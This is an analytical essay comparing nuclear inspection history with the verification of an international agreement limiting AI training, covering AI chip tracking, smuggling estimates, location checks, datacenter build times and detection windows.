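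The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how inspectors concluded in early 2003 that the tubes were most likely for rockets. They read Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed the staff. Iraqi engineers had taken the original tolerances from a few imported rockets before 1987, and several committees had then changed them as the project stalled and restarted. This explained the demanding specifications that had looked suspicious to outsiders. The inspectors also thought Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges.

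A British review led by Lord Butler later found overwhelming evidence that the tubes were for rockets, according to extracts in The Independent. It still found that British intelligence had been right to consider a nuclear purpose. That seems fair, since the tubes were on the control list for good reason. The review criticized British intelligence for leaving important technical doubts out of the dossier it published before the war.

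## Are AI chips easier to follow than centrifuge parts?

AI chips are much easier to count than centrifuge parts, but nearly as hard to track after sale. Before the Iraq war, experts argued over whether the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for rockets or centrifuges. The purpose of an H100 is clear, and outsiders can estimate fairly well how many Nvidia has sold. But these chips are hard to track because companies legally buy them by the million. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025.

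### A few factories

The Khan network could have centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory with about 30 staff, but nobody can make an advanced AI chip that way. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chip's finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors. High-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the step that joins the memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a similar scale.

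They conclude that tracking chips works at any cluster size, unlike satellite surveillance. A 1 MW datacenter can pass for a hospital, but inspectors who registered a chip at the factory could tell it was missing whether it went to a cluster of 100,000 chips or 100. Under the system they describe, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. In the worst case, governments could stop all production of the chips, because so few plants make them.

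This argument is convincing for chips made after such a system starts, but it doesn't cover the millions already sold, which inspectors would have to find by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only whether the system is technically possible, and closing TSMC's most profitable production lines would meet a lot of commercial and political resistance. They accept that thieves could take chips in transit, which matters more as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

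The high price of a large cluster also helps investigators. In one of the smuggling cases below, about 5,600 H100s cost $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost $2.5 billion. By comparison, the Khan network's order from the Malaysian factory was worth about $3.4 million.

### Working out who owns the chips

Chip companies rarely publish the number they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly works backwards from money. For Nvidia, it starts with the revenue that the company reports:

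number of chips = revenue / average price.

A company that earned $30 billion in a quarter from chips with an average price of $30,000 would have sold about a million. Analysts estimate roughly which models those were, and Nvidia has sometimes announced totals that can be used to check the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* describes the methods needed for other companies. For Google's own chips, Epoch estimates what Google paid Broadcom, its main supplier, and divides by a price per chip based on the cost of the parts. For Amazon's chips, Epoch starts with the size of Amazon's datacenters. In most of the resulting ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

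Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten take their ownership figures from this work. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom it counts as one group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

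Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

The count is also getting old. Epoch AI's ownership data run only to the end of 2025, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total. Its sales figures are newer, and its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with more than half sold after the ownership data end.

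Koopmanschap and Barten's upper bound of about a million hidden chips comes from these numbers and assumes that analysts could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million. The bound is weaker than it looks because nobody has located the other chips. Epoch AI has only inferred from accounts and spending that certain companies probably bought them. A 5% error in its estimate of the world total would be about a million H100-equivalents, so subtracting the known owners' chips from the total can rule out a secret project with 10 million H100s but not one with 100,000.

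A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they train on from cloud companies. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of China's share, so they appear under another buyer or in the unidentified remainder.

A newer count uses customs records instead of company accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is nearly double the 5.5% of world computing that the ownership count gives Chinese customers. Smuggling could explain most of the difference. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, raises China's share in the ownership count to about 9%. The two counts cover different periods, so the close match after this adjustment could partly be luck.

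### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled to China. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have provided between 1% and 30% of China's capacity for running AI models that year, with a median of 6%.

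The basic method was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers openly offering banned chips, which is possible because selling them isn't illegal in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which borrows this part of the method, assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

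75 sellers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips,

close to the CNAS median. The range is very wide because the journalists spoke to only some of the sellers, and few of those gave reliable volumes. Sellers also have reasons to exaggerate their stock, and two of them may advertise the same shipment.

Epoch AI made a second estimate using indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that alleged diversion, meaning that chips were sent to someone other than the declared buyer. The alleged cases total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's model reduces this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increases it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

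The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators are assumed to discover. In a simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation, counting three-quarters of the largest case, half of the second largest and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports of this kind are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to 150,000. If investigators discover 10% of all smuggling, the true total is 1.5 million. If they discover 25%, it is about 600,000, and if they discover 80%, it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000.

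Epoch AI drew its central assumption, a 25% discovery rate, from outside the chip trade. It relied partly on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where the figure is about a third. Epoch explains that catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, so the rate should be higher than for drugs. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates to get 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes this range narrower than either estimate's own, but the true uncertainty is larger because their errors are related. Both estimates rely heavily on the same few press investigations, and they probably count some of the same chips. Still, the low end is nearly three times the computing capacity of the first 100,000-chip clusters.

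### How the cases came to light

The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people linked to it, including a senior executive, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a company in South-East Asia. They explicitly allege that only $510 million of these servers reached China, during a few weeks in the spring of 2025, but they also say that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most went on to China. They allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to fool inspectors.

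The second largest case, Megaspeed, comes from a press investigation rather than a prosecution. Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's list of the servers at Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, and Nvidia says it found no sign of diversion. C4ADS (2026), which also traced diverted chips through trade data and government records, found that Megaspeed's ownership network may have ties to China.

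| Case | Alleged size | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, charged in the United States, 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers, up to 141,000 H100-equivalents | First clue unclear; officials had blocked shipments to the buyer long before the charges |
| Megaspeed, Singapore, no charges known | About 50,000 chips, 111,000 H100-equivalents | Reporters compared imports with Nvidia's list |
| Three men charged with fraud in Singapore, 2025 | $390 million of servers, about 15,600 chips | Anonymous tip |
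| Hao Global, guilty plea in Texas, 2025 | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | First clue unclear |
| ALX Solutions, charged in California, 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | An export officer couldn't find the declared customer in Singapore |
| Janford Realtor, charged in Florida, 2025 | 400 older A100s | First clue unclear |

Investigators had plenty of records in these cases, but the records often looked fine. Usually a person gave the smugglers away, or somebody checked whether the goods or the customer existed. The smugglers' own messages helped too. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, May 2026) describes texts that showed how chips reached China and Russia.

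How much a loss of chips matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Under the earlier assumptions about training speed, the 400 A100s in the Florida case, worth about 126 H100s, could perform 10²⁴ operations in six months, which would break the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. All the servers in the Supermicro case could reach 10²⁷ operations in about five and a half months if installed in one cluster. Most smugglers sell to many buyers, so a total for the black market is a poor guide to the largest cluster any one buyer has.

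### What customs data adds

The Khan network lied to customs officials wherever it shipped goods. China doesn't ban importing the chips that smugglers bring in, so they only need to lie to officials on the exporting side. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

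Comparing importers' and exporters' records of the same trade is an old method, and the gap here is too large to be a rounding error. But importers usually record the country where goods were made, while exporters record where they think the goods are going, so a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore or Hong Kong could legally create the same mismatch. A gap in annual totals also doesn't identify the sender of any shipment. Investigators can still use it to decide which border to watch, and Washington was already interested in this one. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country.

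Records of individual shipments can identify companies, but the shipments they reveal tend to be small. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an open-source research group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, with one route running through Vietnam. Together they were worth $642,060, enough for about 25 chips at the price above. Someone moving tens of thousands of chips has more reason to disguise the paperwork. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they cover only six months of government records and only chips that the documents name.

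### Using chips without moving them

A developer can also use chips in another country. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. According to the report, they planned to train models on Nvidia chips in datacenters there and take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

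No chip crossed a border in this account, so customs checks would have found nothing. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent foreign cloud computing, subject to restrictions on certain users and uses. Its smuggling estimate excludes this rented computing, and its ownership count assigns it to the cloud company. Even if tracking showed that every chip was in a registered building, it could miss a forbidden training run. Finding such a run would require cloud companies to know who their customers are and what they are computing.

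This problem has no close equivalent in enrichment. A state that paid another country to enrich uranium would have to ship the material home, whereas someone could carry a trained model home on a drive in their luggage.

### Checking a chip's location

Location verification would let a chip's seller or a government check roughly where it is after the sale. The best-known design measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has. The signature shows which chip answered. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

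greatest possible distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within about 1,000 km, or 1,500 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. The Chinese coast is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

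A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. The chip could be in China, or in Malaysia on a bad connection. A chip that never replies may be in a smuggler's datacenter or switched off in a warehouse. The check therefore works best for clearing honest owners, which leaves inspectors a shorter list of unresponsive chips to look for. If 1% of 10 million chips stopped replying, that list would have 100,000 entries, but a cloud company with 50,000 chips missing at once would stand out immediately.

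The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key from a chip, installs the key in a device near Singapore and uses the chip elsewhere. That might be too much trouble for a trader with 400 chips but not for a state with a good laboratory. A location check also wouldn't catch the engineers in Malaysia, because the chips they used were where they were supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. The United States had not made these checks compulsory when a congressional committee recommended in 2026 that Congress pass the bill. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software that could check a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers would choose not to.

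### Chips made in China

Counting chips through foreign suppliers works less well as China makes more of its own. Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, according to Epoch AI's ownership study. The pause in Nvidia's exports was a major reason. Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip sales as Nvidia does, so Epoch AI uses other analysts' estimates and assigns all of Huawei's chips to China as a group. It can't tell which company or ministry has them.

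Huawei produces a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar figure, falling to 2% in 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei would make far more chips than public estimates suggested. The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only memory made in China. Smuggled memory would help, but Huawei wouldn't be competitive even with ten times as much usable memory as China makes.

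These are good reasons to doubt that China could soon match American companies, but they are less reassuring about a secret cluster, which doesn't need to match those companies. If Nvidia sold 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 600,000, about as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years.

An agreement could put inspectors in Chinese factories, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose. A secret factory for advanced chips would be harder to hide than the clusters it supplied, but a declared factory could understate its output. Chipmakers discard defective chips and closely guard the share that works. If a plant made parts for a million chips and reported that 40% worked when 60% did, it could hide 200,000 chips without building anything new. Inspectors would have to count working chips as they left the line or weigh the scrap, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

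### A year's head start

The most specific estimate of what a state could divert comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The scenario recommends, rather than forecasts, that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It estimates how many chips China could hide before signing.

By one estimate, a well-run Chinese effort starting one year before the agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It covers the computing hidden when the agreement starts and doesn't include the chance that someone discovers the project later. The team that made the estimate remains very uncertain about it, and its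 members had different intuitions.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If that is the total when the agreement begins, these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The group's median is about 1.5 million, and the secret project in the scenario has about 500,000. At the training speed used earlier, 500,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six and a half weeks.

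The paper argues that such a project would still progress slowly, because about half of the world's 200 million chips would be doing AI research openly and the secret project would have only 0.5% as much computing power. This is a fair point if secret projects need a lot of computing to discover new methods, but it is less persuasive if they can copy methods from others. The paper accepts that algorithms spread to secret projects more easily than chips do, and its plan limits research on better algorithms for this reason.

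The estimate looks optimistic given how many chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI's central figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and the low end of its range was 1.4%, the top of the AI Futures range. The smugglers had no obvious state plan, but they had more than a year, and Washington had only a small staff to enforce its rules. Much of the smuggling also left evidence, as the indictments show, and the AI Futures figure excludes diversion that the United States could prove.

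The comparison could also understate the risk, because besides smuggling chips, China could fail to declare ones it had bought legally or made itself. In Epoch AI's count, Chinese customers openly owned 5.5% of the world's computing at the end of 2025, and a quarter of that would be about 1.4% of the total. Whether China could hide that much would depend on how well other governments knew where the chips were before the agreement, and Epoch AI's count lists their owners only as "China".

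## How much warning does construction give?

A state that has hidden its chips can't train anything until it has put them in a building with power and cooling. That work gives other governments time to notice the project and stop it. If they recognise a new campus within a month of construction starting, they might have a year and a half to act. If the state refits an old factory and nobody notices until cooling equipment appears outside, they might have five months.

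These are estimates of the detection window, the time between the moment others recognise a project and the moment it yields what they wanted to prevent:

detection window = build time + operating time − recognition delay.

Build time runs from the first work on the site to start-up. Operating time is how long the facility must then run, such as the year or so a reactor needs to make enough plutonium for one bomb, or the length of an AI training run. Recognition delay runs from the first work on the site until someone realises what the project is. Governments then have to confirm their suspicion, agree on a response and carry it out before the operating time ends.

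Warning time is the time from when outsiders recognise a facility to when it starts operating, or build time minus recognition delay. A slow project therefore gives no extra warning if outsiders recognise it only just before start-up, which is roughly what happened in Syria.

### Three nuclear windows

| Site | Work began | Others recognised it | Started running | Recognition delay | Time left before start-up |
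|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2001 | August 2002 | Pilot plant June 2003; main hall spring 2007 | 1 to 2 years | 10 months for the pilot plant; over 4 years for the main hall |
| Fordow | 2006, after earlier work in 2002–04 | September 2009 | December 2011 | About 3 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Spring 2007 | Never; bombed September 2007 | About 6 years | Probably weeks or months |

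The recognition dates for Natanz and Fordow are the dates the sites were publicly identified, and American agencies probably recognized them sooner. The date work began at Fordow is also disputed. Iran told the IAEA that it began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

Natanz gave the longest warning, partly because Iran suspended enrichment for much of the time between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The pause gave governments more time for their next response.

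Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. At one separative work unit (SWU) a year each, they would have needed 20 months to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. But Iran was already making 3.5% enriched uranium at Natanz, and starting from that would have taken about 1,500 SWU, or six months. If Iran had meant to use Fordow for a bomb, governments that learned of the plant in September 2009 would have had 27 months before start-up and about six more before the uranium was ready.

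For Al Kibar, the formula overstates how long governments had to carry out an air strike. The reactor would have needed about a year of running to make enough plutonium for one bomb, and Syria would then have had to reprocess the fuel. By the formula, governments that identified the reactor in the spring of 2007 had well over a year to respond. But bombing a reactor that has been running can scatter radioactive material, so anyone considering an air strike had to act before start-up. Israel took about five months to strike.

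The six-year delay in Syria had little to do with how often satellites passed overhead, since they had photographed the construction all along.

### How long datacenters take to build

Epoch AI's range of one to 3.6 years for building the largest datacenters runs from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power, which many sites pass before they are finished. Much of the range was a forecast. When Epoch AI published it in November 2025, it expected five sites to pass 1 GW during 2026, including Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Both seem to have been late. According to Epoch AI, the computers at Colossus 2 still needed only 490 MW in early April and reached 946 MW by mid-June. That puts the 1 GW mark 13 to 15 months after land clearing, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene uses 147 MW, so the site passes 1 GW with its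 seventh building, which Epoch AI expected around the start of November.

A forbidden training run may need far less than 1 GW, so the time to build the first large cluster is more relevant than the time to reach 1 GW. It can also be much shorter.

| Site | What was there before | Work began | First large cluster running | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Undeveloped land | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025, about 127,000 H100-equivalents | 483 |
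| Colossus 2 | An existing building, with land cleared beside it | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025, 278,000 | 233 |
| Colossus 1 | A vacant Electrolux factory | 24 April 2024 | 2 September 2024, 100,000 | 131 |

xAI says that it built the first system at Colossus in about 122 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. The satellite record roughly supports this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work from a new road on the site and has 100,000 H100s running 131 days later. xAI also says it doubled the system in another 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the doubled capacity to February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. The company may have counted chips when workers installed them rather than when they were running.

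The two fastest sites both started with an existing building, but the same company built them, in an unusual hurry. Ordinary projects take longer. The Federation of American Scientists says they usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The data firm Sightline Climate puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

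The amount of warning also depends on what counts as the start of construction. At Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 9 February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction began that September and seven buildings were running within seven months. An observer who saw the clearing would have had twice as much warning as one who waited for the official start.

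The date construction ends can be just as uncertain. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence that a building is running, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. That is a sensible average for companies, but a builder in a hurry could start sooner.

The rest of the window is the training run. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Meta recorded 54 days of its largest Llama 3 run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, which is 57 days. These figures may be out of date, since companies now say less about their largest models. But companies have a reason to keep runs to a few months, because the longer a run lasts, the older its methods are by the time it ends.

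 The two cases below assume a run of 90 days.

### Two worked cases

Consider two secret projects that each end with 100,000 H100s running. The first is a new campus built at Abilene's pace, 483 days from land clearing to start-up. Satellites would photograph the clearing within days, but suppose analysts take 30 days to work out what it is for. The second project refits a factory at the pace of Colossus 1, in 131 days, and nobody outside notices until chillers are standing beside it. At Colossus 2, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers 58 days before the first cluster started. If the refit follows the same pattern, the recognition delay is 131 − 58 = 73 days. With a 90-day training run, the windows are

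new campus: 483 + 90 − 30 = 543 days

refitted factory: 131 + 90 − 73 = 148 days.

The operating time also depends on what an agreement forbids. The next table uses the training speed assumed earlier.

| What the agreement forbids | Training time | Window, new campus | Window, refitted factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁵ operations | 2 days | 455 days | 60 days |
| A 90-day run | 90 days | 543 days | 148 days |
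| A run of 10²⁷ operations | 231 days | 684 days | 289 days |

American inspectors entered the tunnels at Kumchang-ri about 270 days after the suspicion became public. A response that slow would fit inside every window for the new campus, but for the refitted factory it would fit only in the table's bottom row, with less than three weeks to spare. Israel took five months to respond in 2007, which is about as long as the whole window for a 90-day run. If an agreement required its members to admit inspectors within two weeks, even 60 days of warning would be useful.

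The figures for the new campus depend on when analysts recognise a building site as a datacenter, which is hard early on. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman, satellite images showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Without an announcement, an analyst would have had little reason to think of AI. If analysts instead recognise the campus when its first shell is complete, the window is about a year. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, dates that stage at Abilene to December 2024, roughly nine months before the building started running, and a 90-day run adds the remaining three months. If analysts wait for the cooling equipment, the new campus gives the same 148 days as the refit, despite its extra year of construction.

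The refit case may understate the warning time. Builders often have to add a road or a substation, and someone who already suspects the factory could notice these before the chillers arrive.

### What shortens the window

An old factory can provide a power connection as well as a building. OpenAI's Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, is at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation, so Epoch AI expects it to draw from the grid. An existing datacenter is an even better starting point. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional datacenter in 2017 and turned to AI in early 2025. Epoch AI projected that Prometheus's power would rise from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, according to GlobeSt, a property news site. Reusing a building also leaves analysts without images taken before the roof goes on.

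Prefabrication has saved less time than its users hoped. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to use precast and prefabricated parts to deliver the first 50 MW of a datacenter for the cloud company Nebius in four months. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that it took 10 to 11 months, which is still quick by the industry's standards. The shell went up fast, but fitting the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. Prefabrication therefore shortens the early stages, which are easiest to see from above, but not the later work, which happens largely indoors.

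A state that moves chips from another site doesn't have to wait for deliveries. At eight per server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, which weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Moving them would take on the order of a hundred truckloads, which is little traffic for an industrial site. The state would still need to prepare the destination, but it could do that before moving the chips.

The warning window is shortest when a finished datacenter is put to a new use. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by 1 June. Images from that June showed no major changes since February. The agreement was public and legal, but it shows that 276,000 H100-equivalents can pass to a new user within weeks without any construction. If a state secretly switched a permitted datacenter to a forbidden training run,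 construction would give no warning, and the window for detecting the run would last only as long as the run itself.

### What lengthens it

Electricity is the most common cause of delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, utilities are struggling to connect new sites, and buyers who ordered jet engines in 2025 to generate power expected delivery between 2028 and 2030. xAI avoided much of the wait for a grid connection. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes the two sites as running mainly on their own gas turbines and batteries, with grid power only at Colossus 1.

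Generating power on site can also cause delays. Oracle planned two gas-fired power plants for its campus in New Mexico. State regulators found that one of them could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, though its developer had requested a limit of about 249. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and his co-authors now expect the site's first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that customers would have capacity in the first half of 2027.

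A government hiding its own datacenter could overrule regulators and neighbours, and could use the power supply of a factory it had closed. It would have more trouble with shortages of equipment and skilled workers. Construction executives told the Financial Times that American sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, and a secret project would have fewer to choose from because it could recruit only people it trusted.

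Waiting for chips slows open projects too. Epoch AI notes that buying tens of thousands of chips involves long negotiations and delivery times, and expects lead times to grow as companies need new datacenters and chip factories. A state that had stockpiled its chips before an agreement would avoid this delay.

### Builders who run late

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of American datacenter projects due that year were at risk of missing their deadlines by more than three months. The newspaper relied on SynMax, which analyses satellite images. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* dates the report to 16 April.

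SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* explains how the company estimates when a datacenter will start operating. SynMax records when the developer clears the land and when the first structure goes up, then applies the build times of earlier projects. It says it uses no permits or interviews, though Tom's Hardware describes a check against both, which the Financial Times may have added. One of SynMax's examples was due to start on 30 June 2026, but its central estimate was 20 April 2027. The builder had cleared the land in September 2025 and put up the first structures in March 2026, and the shell was still unfinished in late April. SynMax's four published examples imply 15 to 21 months from land clearing to operation, and it expected one of them to finish early.

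Oracle's site in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed building work on only one of six cleared plots. Oracle and OpenAI both disputed this evidence of a delay, saying the project was on schedule. So far the evidence still points to a delay, since Epoch AI listed the site's computing power as zero in July.

This is good evidence that outsiders can follow a known site without its owner's cooperation. It also matters for the detection window, because a government that believed the June 2026 date in SynMax's example would think it had ten months less than it probably did, and might act rashly.

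Cooling equipment can still mislead analysts about whether a site has started operating. At the Nebius site in New Jersey, Knuhtsen and his co-authors took the installed chillers as a sign that the first 25 MW had been delivered around October 2025. SynMax flew a thermal camera over a 50 MW building there with the same reported start date. The cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building wasn't running.

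Analysts agree much less about total construction in the United States. Sightline Climate estimated that about 12 GW of American capacity was due in 2026 and that only about 5 GW of it was under construction. Knuhtsen and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They say their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months for datacenters that the big cloud companies build, and by less than 5% for those they rent. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in the others being wrong, but it makes a strong objection that Sightline counted speculative announcements as real projects. If analysts can disagree this much about a country where companies publicise their plans, a count of secret projects would be far less reliable.

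Past build times are also a poor guide to a crash programme. An analyst who saw the first work at Colossus 1 in April 2024 and assumed the 15 to 21 months implied by SynMax's examples would have predicted that it would start operating between July 2025 and January 2026. But the first 100,000 chips were running by September 2024.

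## What would confirm a suspicion?

A government that notices a suspicious site still has to find out what the site is for before the detection window closes. If the site may be nuclear and the state lets inspectors in, they can usually settle the question by measuring uranium and plutonium directly. Inspectors inside a suspected datacenter could quickly tell whether it held AI chips. They would find it much harder to establish what the chips had computed, and most of the methods proposed for that haven't been developed yet.

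### Counting nuclear material

At declared sites, inspectors mostly check accounts. The operator records all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays, and for any period

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors weigh and sample some of the containers to check these figures. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved anything. The measured amount never matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Accounting therefore works best where the material is in items inspectors can count, such as fuel rods or gas cylinders.

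Inspectors visit more often where a state could quickly turn its nuclear material into a bomb. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### Uranium dust at Al Kibar

Environmental sampling can reveal what a state has left out of its accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths or scoop up soil, and laboratories search the samples for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. A uranium oxide particle of that size contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, around 90 million of those are uranium-235, which is enough for a laboratory to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 and tell whether the material has been enriched.

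Al Kibar, the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007, was a hard test of environmental sampling. Inspectors did not reach the site until 23 June 2008, more than nine months later. The IAEA (2010) reported that Syria let them take samples but refused to show them documents, debris or equipment from the building. The IAEA (2009) reported that the samples still contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Syria had declared no uranium of that type.

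Syria first blamed the particles on the missiles that Israel had used, but they didn't match that explanation. In August 2009 it argued that the building had still been under construction and couldn't have been the source, according to a second IAEA report that year (2009). It also said that it had disposed of the debris. Routine samples from a small declared reactor in Damascus had turned up more undeclared uranium, Albright and Brannan (2009) pointed out in *IAEA Report on Syria*. Syria's account of that uranium didn't fit the agency's findings either, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Disputes Syrian Uranium Claims*.

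The natural uranium particles were good evidence that Syria had hidden nuclear material, but they couldn't show by themselves that the building was a reactor. They were consistent with the photographs taken inside, because a reactor like Yongbyon's uses natural uranium as fuel. The IAEA also considered the building's layout and Syria's purchases before reaching its 2011 conclusion.

Other governments had told the agency about three more sites that might be connected to the reactor. The agency asked to visit them in 2008 but, after 16 years of refusals, could not take samples until 2024. At one site, it also found particles of processed natural uranium, which had survived the delay, according to Ynet's *UN finds uranium traces at Syria nuclear site destroyed by Israel*. The new Syrian government said it couldn't explain the particles, and the agency hadn't decided what they meant.

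### Access to undeclared places

Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, which made it easier to keep inspectors away from those three sites. Under the protocol, inspectors can generally arrive on 24 hours' notice and take samples, and states must report even work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts.

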